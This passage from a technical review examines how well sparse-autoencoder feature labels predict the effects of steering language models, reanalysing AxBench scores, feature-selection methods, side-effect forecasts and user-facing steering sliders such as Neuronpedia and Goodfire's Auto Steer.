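Here z is the label. A second language model, the scorer, reads a passage followed by the words "The above passage contains an amplified amount of", and p(z) is the probability it gives to the label coming next. If the label "reputation" has a probability of 1 in 10,000 after the unsteered text and 1 in 1,000 after the steered text, it contributes log 10, or about 2.3.

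For each feature, Paulo and colleagues took 40 passages that activated it and cut each off at the first activating token. They used ten to write a label from the tokens whose probability rose most under steering, and the other 30 to score that label. In the scoring runs, they added the feature's decoder direction from the last token of the prompt onwards while the model generated up to eight more tokens. They compared features only at equal KL divergence, because the effect of steering strong enough to make the model repeat one word would be too easy to describe.

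At layer 32, the features whose activation labels scored worst tended to have slightly better intervention scores. A short phrase could describe the effects of many features that the usual pipeline would have called uninterpretable. Paulo and colleagues call these output features. Unlike Arad and colleagues, who later used the same term, they don't use a score based on the logit lens to identify them. The negative correlation was weak, and several other layers showed little correlation. In early layers, nearly every feature had a low intervention score.

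The correlation also compares two labels for each feature, one written from its activity and the other from its effect, so it doesn't measure how well an activation label predicts steering. It does show that a pipeline that discards features with poor activation labels will discard some with clear effects.

Two controls make intervention scoring more convincing. Labels shuffled between features scored lower than the real ones, and so did labels written for features of an SAE with random directions. The random features had effects that the labelling model couldn't describe, even in late layers.

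### What a passing label can still get wrong

A label built from a list of tokens can only describe things that tokens express. Gur-Arieh and colleagues say their methods may miss positional features, for example, which track a word's position in the text. These lists can also miss changes in tone or reasoning, as can the twenty tokens behind the output score. The tests would not reveal the omission, because 8 or 25 tokens are too few to show a change in how a model reasons.

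The judge's instructions also favour word lists. They tell Gemini to look for the label's literal words or themes, and warn that the texts may be noisy but contain keywords. VocabProj labels summarise the words that a feature promotes, so a judge that searches for words has a good chance of picking the right set even if the label doesn't capture the text's main meaning.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues checked the judge against three graduate students on 100 features, and it passed a statistical test for whether a model can replace human annotators. In a separate study, six students rated labels for 100 Gemma features directly. They agreed that MaxAct was better on inputs, VocabProj was better on outputs and the combination was best on both, but VocabProj's advantage on outputs was smaller than in the automatic test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think people struggle to notice subtle changes across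 many texts. People may also have given less credit for a stray keyword.

The labels can also leave out how a feature's effect varies with the sign and strength of steering. Half of the texts in each set come from negative clamping, which suppresses the feature, and the labelling model sees promoted and suppressed tokens together. In one set, the feature was labelled as urgent global issues such as epidemics. The positive texts fit this label, covering epidemics, crises and invasions, but the negative texts were about film releases and website design, which the label didn't mention. Gemma's disclaimer feature produced the collective "we" only at negative strengths, so a label that described only its positive effects would omit this one.

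A label can also pass the test when steering is too strong to be useful. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues raised the KL targets to 0.5 and 1 on 800 Gemma features, the judge did about as well as before, but more of the text became incoherent. With a feature labelled as buying and downloading products, the model wrote "purchase" over and over. The label is correct, and a judge would easily match it to that text. The published scores pool four clamping values, so they can't be used to tell at which values a label holds.

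The random features used for comparison also make the test easier, because they are usually about something unrelated and a vague label is enough to find the right set. A judge could probably use the label "politics" to pick out the texts from Anthropic's pro-life feature, but that label wouldn't reveal the feature's effect on immigration answers. A harder test would compare the feature with its closest neighbours, such as the five coffee features from the Llama audit, and the judge would also have to say what else had changed in the text.

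### SAEs with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) challenges the kind of inference that treats steered text fitting a label as strong evidence that the SAE has found something real in the model. The paper uses the standard tests to compare ordinary SAEs with three versions in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values. One version had random decoder directions that never changed, and another had a random encoder. In the third, called "soft-frozen", each decoder direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

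The causal test used the same kind of edit that Hoang and colleagues used to find value-like features. A learned mask swaps feature values so that the model's output places Paris in Japan, for example, without changing other facts about the city. The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.728 and the ordinary one 0.720. The soft-frozen SAE's features were nearly as easy to label, scoring 0.88 against 0.90 on a test of whether labels predict activity. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that neither result can prove that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

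The fully random versions did worse than that comparison suggests. An edit that changed nothing would score 0 on the target fact and 1 on the other facts, for an average of 0.5. The SAE with a fixed random decoder scored about 0.56, not far above that, and the one with a random encoder scored 0.64. On layer 19, every version, including the ordinary SAE, scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the test can't distinguish them there.

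The soft-frozen SAE is also less random than its name suggests. Let r be a random starting direction and f the direction of a real concept, both of length 1. In a space of 2,304 dimensions they will be nearly perpendicular, so 0.8r + 0.6f has a length of about 1. Its cosine similarity is about 0.8 with r, which satisfies the constraint, and about 0.6 with f. Steering by 10 in this direction would push the model 6 along the concept and 8 along a random direction. In Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's tests on Gemma, random pushes did far less damage than feature pushes of the same size.

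Korznikov and colleagues call the adjustments "vanishingly small", but their results with tighter limits suggest that the adjustments matter. The second column gives the largest cosine similarity that a direction could have with a concept perpendicular to its starting point:

| Minimum similarity to random start | Room to learn a concept | Variance explained | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary SAE) | 1 | 0.852 | 0.720 |
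| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.681 |
| 1 (fixed) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.562 |

Editing hardly gets worse until very little learning is possible, and then it drops sharply. This could happen if a direction is mostly random but has a modest component along a real concept. Ordinary SAEs may contain such directions too. Korznikov and colleagues examined one SAE after 10% of its training. Its reconstruction was already close to its final quality, but its decoder directions still had similarities of around 0.8 to their random starting points.

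Successful steering can show that pushing along a direction tends to produce a certain kind of text, which is what a user wants to know, but not that the direction is a unit the model itself uses. The causal editing test doesn't even show what kind of text a single feature tends to produce, because its mask changes many features at once and doesn't depend on their labels. The random SAE in Paulo and colleagues' experiment is a closer comparison for someone steering one feature at a time. In that experiment, the trained features' effects were clearly easier to describe than those of the random SAE's features.

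## Choosing features by how well they steer

Another fix is to find out which features steer well and use only those. This is needed because a label can describe a feature's effect correctly even when the effect is too weak, too erratic or too damaging to fluency to be useful. Much of the evidence comes from AxBench, the benchmark on which Wu and colleagues found that SAE features steered worse than much simpler methods.

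### What AxBench measures

AxBench's Concept500 test set has 1,000 examples, each pairing a concept with an SAE feature from layer 20 or 31 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The concept is the feature's Neuronpedia label, so the test resembles picking a feature by its label. The steered model answers ten ordinary instructions for each concept. Five answers are used to choose the steering strength, and the other five count towards the score.

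As in the Eiffel Tower experiments, a language model marks each answer from 0 to 2 for concept, relevance and fluency, and the score is the harmonic mean of the three marks. The model is instructed to judge relevance only by whether the answer is on the right topic, so a wrong or useless answer can still get full marks.

Arad and colleagues list the scores that Wu and colleagues reported:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
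|---|---|---|
| Prompt that asks for the concept | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT (trained edit to the model's internal vectors) | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA (small trained addition to the model's weights) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference between average vectors | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature chosen by label | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE feature chosen by detection | 0.186 | 0.143 |

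An answer's combined score is either zero or at least 1, because the lowest three marks that avoid a zero are all 1. An average of 0.191 means that at least 81% of the answers scored zero, because they left out the concept, had nothing to do with the instruction or were unreadable. With prompting, at least 54% of the answers must have scored above zero, since no answer can score more than 2.

For the last row, Wu and colleagues chose the feature whose activity best distinguished examples with the concept from examples without it. This feature steered no better than the one with the matching label, so inaccurate activation labels are unlikely to be the main reason for the low scores.

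The comparison somewhat disadvantages SAEs. The four methods between prompting and the SAE rows all learn from examples of the concept, while an SAE learns its features without concept labels. Prompting also benefits from the model's training to follow instructions. But someone who wants text about a concept can use a prompt, so prompting is a reasonable standard for practical use.

### Filtering by output score

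Arad and colleagues thought that SAEs had done badly partly because many of the chosen features were poor at steering. They repeated the test and dropped features whose output score, the probability that strong steering gives to the feature's own top tokens, was below a threshold:

| Minimum output score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
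| 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

They describe the result as a nearly threefold improvement, which is true relative to Wu and colleagues' scores of 0.191 and 0.140. But their own features scored well above those figures even before filtering. Filtering raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31. At layer 31, about three quarters of the gain over Wu and colleagues' score was present before filtering.

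Arad and colleagues suggest that the unfiltered scores differ because they sampled different instructions or because the judge is unstable. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge and chose the source of most instructions by whether the concept concerned text, mathematics or code. Wang and colleagues, who also follow AxBench, used GPT-4o mini as the judge and took all their instructions from Alpaca-Eval.

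The order of averaging also affects the score. Wang and colleagues describe taking the harmonic mean of each answer's marks and then averaging across answers. Arad and colleagues first averaged each of the three marks over a concept's five answers and then took the harmonic mean. Suppose one answer gets 2 for the concept, 0 for relevance and 2 for fluency, and another gets 0, 2 and 2. Each answer's harmonic mean is zero, so the first method gives zero. The second method averages the marks to 1, 1 and 2 and gives 1.2, although neither answer did what the user wanted.

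Averaging first can never lower the result, so comparing 0.546 with the other methods' scores is risky. Arad and colleagues say that their filtered features reached 90.7% of the best comparable method's score at layer 20. That percentage matches a comparison with LoRA, which scored 0.602. Compared with ReFT-r1, which scored 0.630, it would be 87%.

Filtering also removes concepts from the test, because each concept is paired with one feature. Arad and colleagues don't say how many pairs passed the filter, but their average scores limit how many could have. At layer 20, the average was 0.293 over all pairs and 0.546 over the pairs that passed. If a share k passed, those pairs contribute 0.546k to the overall average. The rest cannot score below zero, so k can be at most 0.293/0.546, or 54%. The filter therefore removed at least 46% of the concepts at layer 20, as long as both averages come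 from the same steered answers. The same calculation gives at least 18% at layer 31.

The prompting and LoRA scores, however, are averages over every concept. If a few hundred concepts were too vague or too strange for any method, dropping them would have raised those scores too. A fairer comparison would have tested prompting and LoRA on only the concepts that passed the filter.

The filter is fast enough to use in practice. Computing an output score took 6 seconds per feature on one graphics card, so scoring a 16,384-feature SAE would take a little over a day.

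### Features matched to people's tags

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) changed both the features and their labels. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, including cooking, law and sports, where users add tags such as "baseball" to their questions. A feature gets a tag as its label if the feature is active on posts with that tag and inactive on the others.

For each feature, they measured the share of tokens in a post on which it was active. If the share was above a threshold, they counted this as a prediction that the post had the tag. They then scored the predictions with a variant of F1, a standard measure of how well predictions match the truth:

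calibrated F1 = 2TP / (2TP + w × FP + FN)

w = (1 − π₀)π / (π₀(1 − π))

TP is the number of tagged posts the feature finds, FP is the number of posts without the tag that it picks out, and FN is the number of tagged posts it misses. The share of posts with the tag is π, and π₀ is a constant set to 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, w is about 10, so a false alarm counts about ten times as much as a miss.

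Suppose 100 posts out of 10,000 have the tag "baseball". At a low threshold, a feature picks out 60 of them and 20 other posts. At a high threshold, it picks out 40 of them and only 2 others. Ordinary F1, where w is 1, is higher at the low threshold (0.67 against 0.56), while the calibrated version is higher at the high threshold (0.50 against 0.33). Jørgensen and Hansen preferred the high threshold because people often leave out tags for topics they mention only in passing, and a high threshold selects posts that are mostly about the topic.

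They ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts, dropped features with an output score below 0.001 and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs. They then steered the chat version of Gemma 2 9B at layers 17 and 32, using 20 instructions for each pair. They had tuned the method on layer 32 and seven of the forums, so layer 17 tested it on a new layer.

With labels from several of the forums, the average AxBench score was about as high as LoRA's but still below prompting's. Scores for 100 randomly sampled features with their Neuronpedia labels were close to those of Wu and colleagues, so a more lenient judge is unlikely to explain the improvement.

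Some of the improvement comes from easier concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the tags than on the Neuronpedia labels, and a tag such as "baseball" is easier to work into an answer than a long description of a pattern in text. The LoRA scores are for AxBench's concepts, so LoRA might also have improved on the tags. But easier concepts don't explain all of the improvement. On the concept mark alone, steering came close to prompting when both used the tags, but there was a clear gap when both used Neuronpedia labels. The selected features also steered better than random ones when both kept their Neuronpedia labels.

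Removing the output score from the selection made little difference, so features chosen only by when they were active still steered well. This seems to contradict the last row of the AxBench table and Arad and colleagues' finding that features rarely have both a high input score and a high output score. A possible explanation is that this method favours features that stay active through much of a post. A feature that is active throughout a discussion of baseball would cover more tokens than one that is active only on the word "baseball". It probably also represents the topic, which the model can use to predict many of the words that follow.

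The published examples show problems that a score can hide. With the "dinosaur" feature turned up, the model suggested names such as "Dino Pals" and "Fossil Hunters" for a video channel about applying to graduate school, and the judge gave the answer full marks for relevance. With the "ornithology" feature, the model described the young Walt Disney as a "mousey-looking bird" who grew up among finches and sparrows, but the judge gave the answer zero for the concept. With the "equipment" feature, advice on greener holidays turned into advice about shoes, so even a label based on people's tags can be too broad.

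Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "an exercise in *controlled* damage" and think it is of more interest to researchers than to people running a model as a product. They also tried the method on Llama 3.1 8B but could not steer it well.

### More interpretable SAEs

Across 90 SAEs, Wang and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.298) between how interpretable an SAE's features are and how well they steer, so choosing a more interpretable SAE is not a reliable way to get features that steer better. The correlation varied across the six levels of sparsity and five designs they tested. It was 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 active features per token, 0.18 at both 160 and 320 active features, and −0.22 at 520. It was between 0.32 and 0.42 for four of the designs and −0.20 for the fifth.

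With only 15 SAEs at each level of sparsity, most of these figures are compatible with no relationship, but the one for the sparsest SAEs probably reflects a real one. Wu and colleagues had used less sparse SAEs, which might have explained their poor results. Jørgensen and Hansen checked this with Gemma SAEs that had only 10 or 11 active features per token, and found that sparsity made little difference to steering.

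Wang and colleagues then tried to find the features that steer best within each SAE. Their rule is based on the model's confidence in its likeliest next tokens:

C = −(1/k) × Σ log p_i, summed over the k most likely tokens

ΔC = C with steering − C without steering

Here k is 1, so C depends only on the most likely token. If that token's probability is 20% before steering, C is 1.61. If steering raises the top probability to 80%, C falls to 0.22 and ΔC is −1.39. If steering flattens the prediction so that the top token has a probability of 5%, ΔC is +1.39. The rule keeps features that change C by a large amount in either direction.

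Because the rule ignores what the prediction changes to, a feature that made the model write "E" after every prompt would do very well.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 52.52% over selection by output score, but the averages in the table give gains of 41%, 37% and 13%, or 30% overall. The higher figure may be an average of the percentage gains for individual SAEs, which can be raised a lot by an SAE that started near zero. The selected groups were also small, ranging from the top few in each direction to the top 20% of each SAE's 100 test features, so most concepts were left out here as well.

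They also say that the correlation between interpretability and steering disappears after selection, but the new correlation (−0.069, with a confidence interval that includes zero) is between interpretability and the percentage gain from selection, not how well the selected features steer. Suppose selection raises the steering score of a very interpretable SAE from 0.20 to 0.40 and that of a less interpretable one from 0.10 to 0.25. The less interpretable SAE gains more, 150% against 100%, but still steers worse. The result shows that interpretability does not predict how much an SAE will benefit from selection, but interpretability could still be a weak guide to steering after selection.

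### Forecasting side effects

The output score and the change in confidence both require steering each feature at least once. Duan tried to predict a feature's side effects from measurements made without steering it, such as how close its decoder direction is to others, how often it is active, which features are active at the same time, and how large its direct effect on the logits is.

To check the predictions, Duan steered 300 features in each of four models by adding one unit of the decoder direction at the last token of many passages. Some passages activated the feature strongly, some were random, and others activated it weakly or not at all. If Δ_i is the change in the logits on passage i and Δ̄ is the average change, the stability of the feature's effect is:

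signed stability = average of cos(Δ_i, Δ̄)

absolute stability = average of |cos(Δ_i, Δ̄)|

A feature that changes the logits in the same direction on every passage scores 1 on both signed and absolute stability. If a feature has one effect on two passages and exactly the opposite effect on a third, the cosines are 1, 1 and −1, so signed stability is 1/3 but absolute stability is 1. Signed stability is the more useful measure for steering because a user would care a great deal about such a reversal.

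The other measure is collateral spread, which compares changes in later features with the size of the effect on the output:

collateral per unit effect = (average number of later features that change by more than 0.05) / (average length of Δ_i)

A feature that disturbs three later features and changes the logits by 10 scores 0.3, which is better than the 0.5 for a feature that disturbs one later feature and changes the logits by 2.

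Duan fitted a linear model to the features already steered and used it to predict the results of steering the others. For signed stability, the rank correlation between predictions and measurements was 0.55 in GPT-2 small, 0.59 in Pythia-70M, 0.40 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.45 in Llama 3.1 8B. In every model, these predictions were better than those based on how often or how strongly a feature was active.

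The more practical test was whether the predictions could pick good features. Duan chose 25 to 32 features that the linear model predicted to be clean and as many that it predicted to be messy, then steered both groups on new passages. Stability here is the absolute version:

| Model | Stability: clean | Stability: messy | Collateral: clean | Collateral: messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
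| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.68 | 0.71 (no clear difference) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 | 0.214 (no clear difference) | 0.433 | 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 | 0.212 (no clear difference) | 0.209 | 0.281 |

Selection improved both stability and collateral only in GPT-2 small, where the evidence is stronger for stability. In Llama, it reduced collateral by about a quarter but did not improve stability. In Gemma, it reduced collateral by only 4%, and a small difference in effect size between the groups may account for some of that reduction.

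Stability was also low in the two larger models, whichever features were selected. If the logit changes are equally long and there are many passages, signed stability is roughly the square root of the C_ray score from Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis. A directed ray has a C_ray of at least 0.80, so it would need a stability of about 0.89. Llama's clean features averaged 0.22, which corresponds to a C_ray of about 0.05 at most. Hoang and colleagues had found similarly inconsistent effects when they removed features in Gemma 2 2B, and Duan's results suggest that the effects of adding a small amount of a feature are no more consistent.

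A push of one unit is much smaller than those people use to change a model's text, and the forecasts may not hold for larger pushes. In GPT-2 small, the advantage in collateral had already weakened at a strength of 2. The forecasts also depend on the SAE. When Duan replaced Llama's SAE with one that had four times as many features, the measurements still predicted side effects, but selection helped only with stability, and only when it used the direct effect on the logits. Someone with a new SAE would have to steer a sample of its features and refit the linear model.

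### Crowded directions

A decoder direction's number of close neighbours is one of the easiest things to measure, since it requires only the SAE's weights. Khan and colleagues tested how well this number predicts the steering strength a feature needs. They chose features that were more active on safety-related prompts than on neutral text and that changed the model's output when steered. For each feature, they looked for the lowest strength that raised the refusal rate on 100 prompts by 10 percentage points.

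On an SAE with about 65,000 features at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, 89 of the 100 selected features reached the target. Among these, more crowded features, meaning those with a higher average cosine similarity to their 50 nearest decoder directions, tended to need less strength (rank correlation −0.435). The correlation was −0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and about −0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen3-8B, crowding did not predict the strength needed by the features that reached the target, and the features that failed tended to be the crowded ones.

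Crowding can be used to rank features roughly, but not to set the steering strength. Khan and colleagues tested only a few strengths, and most features on this SAE needed 2, 3 or 5. A regression to predict the strength explained almost none of the variation.

The result may also be specific to the way the features were chosen. In Gemma 2 9B, the neighbours of easily steered features were 3.4 times as well aligned with the average refusal direction as the neighbours of hard-to-steer features. Such neighbours help because they also push towards refusal. But if a coffee feature's nearest neighbours were about tea and wine, crowding might make it harder to get text about coffee alone.

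Choosing crowded features because they need less strength could also make side effects worse, as Duan's results for GPT-2 small suggest.

### Adding the neighbours

A feature's neighbours can also be useful when feature splitting has spread a concept over several similar features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) combines a hundred or more features into a steering vector. The usual way to choose them is to compare each feature's activity on examples with and without the target behaviour and keep the top k.

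Liu and colleagues found that, beyond the first features, this ranking poorly predicts which features steer well. Increasing k from 100 to 1,500 did not steadily improve steering. With k at 100, they also kept the top 50 features and drew the other 50 at random from the next 100 in the ranking. They did this 32 times, and some of the resulting sets steered better than the original top 100.

Their alternative starts from the highest-ranked features and adds each one's nearest neighbours, as long as they are in a larger pool of reasonably ranked features. Each neighbour is weighted by its highest cosine similarity with any of the main features, so a neighbour with a similarity of 0.6 contributes 60% of its usual amount. This recovers features that represent part of the same concept but ranked low because they were less active on the examples.

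Liu and colleagues added this step to four selection methods and tested them on Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 2B. The tasks were to control the sentiment of the text, make it less toxic, and control whether the model relied on its own knowledge or the prompt when the two conflicted. Success rates rose in all 24 comparisons, by between 0.02 and 4.5 percentage points, though most gains were small. Fluency hardly changed. On the knowledge task with Gemma, an ordinary steering vector made without an SAE scored 60.3%, slightly higher than any SAE method with or without neighbours.

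This kind of selection chooses features using examples of the desired behaviour instead of labels. It is therefore less useful to someone who wants to look up a concept and amplify a single feature.

### Concepts with no good feature

Selection is most clearly useful when several features have a suitable label. The three Llama features labelled "references to coffee" behaved very differently at the same strength. A quick steering test could have identified the one that produced fluent text about coffee, and dropping the other two would still have left a feature for coffee.

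When a concept has only one matching feature and that feature steers badly, selection can reveal the problem but can't supply a better feature. This may be common, since the filter at layer 20 removed at least 46% of AxBench's concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen avoided the problem by starting from all the tags in a forum and testing only those with a good match. They suspect that ignoring rare tags helped because an SAE is more likely to learn features for topics that are common in its training text. If so, people with unusual or very specific requests are the least likely to find a feature that works.

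Choosing features by how well they steer can also select one with serious side effects. Anthropic's pro-life feature strongly affected answers about abortion, as its label suggested, so it would score well on a test of that effect alone. But it also changed answers about immigration, which AxBench would not reveal because its judge checks only for the concept, relevance and fluency. Duan's measure of collateral might give some warning, but it counts how many later features change and doesn't identify the behaviour that changes with them.

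A benchmark could reveal missing concepts by fixing the list of concepts in advance and giving a method zero for each concept for which it offers no feature. The filtered features at layer 20 could then score at most 0.293, their score without the filter, because filtering doesn't improve any individual answer. For the concepts that the filter removes, a user would need a prompt or a direction trained on examples.

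## What the mismatch means for steering dials offered to users

People with no training in interpretability can already steer a model. Neuronpedia lets visitors search more than 50 million features and other vectors by label or by the text that activates them. They can then set a slider for each one they choose and chat with the steered model.

### What the interfaces offer

Neuronpedia's guide to these controls, *Steering*, compares them to the Golden Gate Claude demonstration. Each message gets two replies, one from the unsteered model and one from the steered model. According to the guide, a positive strength adds the feature and a negative strength removes it. "Removes" is misleading because the default method adds the feature's vector multiplied by the strength. A negative strength therefore pushes the model in the opposite direction even where the feature is inactive. This is how negative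 steering on Gemma's disclaimer feature produced the collective "we".

An advanced menu offers three steering methods, and the same setting can mean very different things under each. In the toy case with the residual stream vector (5, 5) and the direction d = (0.6, 0.8), a strength of 10 gives:

| Method | Effect on the part of the vector along d, which is 7 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Additive (default) | Adds 10 | (11, 13) |
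| Orthogonal Decomp | Multiplies it by 10 | (42.8, 55.4) |
| Projection Cap | Limits it to 10 | (5, 5), unchanged |

The guide describes these methods but doesn't warn that a label may fail to predict the effect, or that high strengths can make text incoherent. miLLM's *Feature Steering*, the manual for another steering tool, does warn about strength. The tool accepts values from −300 to 300, but the manual advises starting between 5 and 20 and says that values beyond ±100 often cause repetitive or incoherent text. It adds that the effective range depends on the SAE and layer, and the differences can be large. In the Eiffel Tower experiments on Llama, strengths above 20 nearly always produced gibberish, while Gemma's text was still fluent at −200.

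Goodfire, an interpretability company, sold a commercial version called Ember for two Llama models. Goodfire's *Quickstart* lists three ways to find features: searching by meaning, comparing two sets of examples, or describing the desired behaviour to a tool called Auto Steer, which selects the features. Goodfire announced in February 2026 that it had deprecated its demo interface and API. API Evangelist's directory entry *Goodfire* reports that the company is moving its interpretability work to a platform called Silico.

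In November 2024, Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* promised sliders for communication preferences and, in a music model, a way to increase the "classical music" feature by 30%. It claimed that prompting alone could not achieve this. But two months earlier, Goodfire's technical report *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* had said that some features were easy to steer reliably while others that looked very similar had little or no effect.

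### What a labelled dial leads people to expect

Someone who sees a slider labelled "humour" will probably expect it to change how funny the model is, and expect higher settings to make it funnier. They will also expect the slider to change nothing else and to work the same way in every conversation. All four expectations can be wrong, but some failures are more common or harder to notice than others.

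A slider may not change what its label names. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) steered 300 randomly chosen features of Pythia-70M, a very small model, on three prompts each. A language model judged the steered text closer to the feature's label than the unsteered text in only 6.3% of cases. With an SAE trained to keep its weights small, the rate rose to 13.0% among features that received a valid label. The study used one fixed steering strength, so other settings might have worked better, and the rates may not apply to larger models. A slider can also have the opposite effect from the one its label suggests, as when steering Anthropic's "Gender bias awareness" feature increased gender bias.

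Turning a dial further strengthens the concept over part of the range, but the size of the effect is hard to predict. In the earlier example with three possible next tokens, the probability of "Paris" rose at first and then fell. A 30% increase in a feature's activity therefore has no fixed effect on the output. Users can often tell when they have turned the dial too far, because the text deteriorates, and they can then turn it back. A change of voice at negative strengths, as in Gemma, is harder to anticipate, though there is only one clear case of it.

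Side effects are the most serious problem because a user may never see them. A person testing Anthropic's pro-life feature would probably ask only about abortion and miss the change in answers about immigration. In a conversation about safety, nobody would notice the damage to Phi-3 Mini's mathematical ability.

A slider's effect can differ between conversations, so a user may overestimate or underestimate it. At strength 8, the Eiffel Tower feature would have seemed very strong to someone who only asked "Who are you?" and useless to someone who only asked for business ideas. Complete reversals seem rarer with SAE features than with steering vectors, but very few SAE features had a consistent effect on the logits.

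### Auto Steer against prompting

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested a finished product, Auto Steer, instead of individual features. Given a request such as "be funny", Auto Steer generates examples that do and don't show the behaviour, finds SAE features that distinguish them, and chooses a value for each feature. The user doesn't have to rely on labels, so the study mainly tests steering's effects and drawbacks.

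Ten of the researchers' 14 requests asked the model to be funny, professional, creative, concise, empathetic, educational, skeptical, motivational, technical or diplomatic. The other four, which the researchers considered relevant to safety, asked it to be persuasive, emotional, authoritative or misleading. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B then answered 171 MMLU questions, three from each of 57 subjects, and explained their reasoning before choosing each answer.

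Each model answered every question with no request, with the request in the prompt, with Auto Steer, and with both the request and Auto Steer, for 9,576 responses per model. GPT-4o mini wrote weighted criteria for each behaviour and used them to score the responses from 1 to 5. For persuasiveness, for example, a clear argument and an appeal to the audience counted for two points each and confidence for one. GPT-4o mini also scored coherence from 1 to 5, using separate criteria.

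| Model and measure | No request | Prompt | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B: behaviour | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| Llama 8B: coherence | 4.57 | 4.63 | 2.24 | 2.52 |
| Llama 8B: accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B: behaviour | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| Llama 70B: coherence | 4.95 | 4.95 | 3.89 | 4.41 |
| Llama 70B: accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |

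Auto Steer changed behaviour more than prompting did, but it lowered accuracy by 20 points on the smaller model and 13.5 on the larger one. The losses were greatest for behaviours that are unusual in an exam answer. The 8B model's accuracy fell to 32.2% with a request to be funny and to 24.7% with a request to be educational, which is about the same as guessing among four options. Some of this loss came from formatting, because a response without the required answer tag counted as wrong.

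Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting gives the best overall balance, but it kept the models accurate partly because it changed their behaviour very little. On the 70B model, prompting raised the behaviour score by only 0.02, compared with 0.48 for Auto Steer. A more forceful prompt might have changed the behaviour more but also reduced accuracy somewhat.

They also argue that the steering mechanism causes the damage, not the requested behaviours, since prompting for the same behaviours did no harm. That comparison is weak if the prompts barely produced the behaviours. Combining the two methods gives better evidence. On the 8B model, adding a prompt to Auto Steer produced more of the requested behaviour and higher accuracy than Auto Steer alone, so the behaviour can't explain all of the lost accuracy.

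Most behaviour scores were close to 1 or 5, so an average of 3.34 reflects a mixture of failures and complete successes more than a moderate change in each response. A user who wanted a slightly funnier assistant might get one that tells jokes in some answers and none in others.

The study has several limits, most of which Sprejer and colleagues acknowledge. They tested one steering product on one family of models, used only multiple-choice questions, and did not check the judge against human ratings. They also tested Auto Steer only at its default strength, which many users would have encountered, but a lower strength might have preserved more accuracy.

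### Ten dials chosen by label

A user might search for ten concepts and pick the feature with the best label for each. Arad and colleagues filtered out features with output scores below 0.01, which removed about 60% of a random sample. If the user's choices resembled that sample, about six of the ten sliders would be weak. If each slider had an independent 60% chance of being weak, between four and eight would be weak about 90% of the time.

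The true number could be lower for a user who steers at later layers, because the sample covered every layer, including early ones where almost no feature has a high output score. AxBench uses only later layers, and the reasoning applied earlier to the stricter threshold implies that this filter removed at least 13% of its features at layer 20 and at least 15% at layer 31, or at least one or two sliders out of ten.

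Features from later layers don't always make strong sliders, however. Khan and colleagues selected features that were more active on safety prompts and affected the output. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, 2.7% of these features failed to reach the target effect at any strength they tried, compared with 46% at layer 36.

How well a slider works also depends on the kind of concept it controls. People often choose clear, concrete labels, and Jørgensen and Hansen's results with forum tags suggest that such concepts are easier to steer. But a clear label such as "the word 'primary'" can belong to a feature that only detects the word. For a style such as humour, a useful slider may get a low output score because its effect is spread over more than 20 words.

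Results in *From Input to Output* (2026) also raise doubt about how well the output-score filter identifies weak features. The paper compared the filter with a method that selects features using descriptions of both what activates them and what steering them does, testing 500 pairs of concepts and features from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. Averaged over different shares of features kept, the new method's steering scores were 30.5% higher than the filter's and 23.2% higher than with no selection. If both percentages refer to the same measure, the filter scored about 6% lower than no selection.

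So six weak sliders out of ten is a rough starting estimate, and a particular user may see more or fewer. An interface could check the ten features before showing them by computing their output scores, which would take about a minute at Arad and colleagues' speed of six seconds per feature.

Sliders with little of their intended effect can still do harm when a user turns them all up. If the ten directions are perpendicular and have the same strength, their combined push is about 3.2 (√10) times as long as a single one. The four useful directions alone would give a push twice as long as a single one. The other six would add to the risk of broken text while doing little of what the user wanted. Liu and colleagues saw a similar problem when they combined many features. Those with little or negative effect eventually outweighed the helpful ones.

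### Designing better dials

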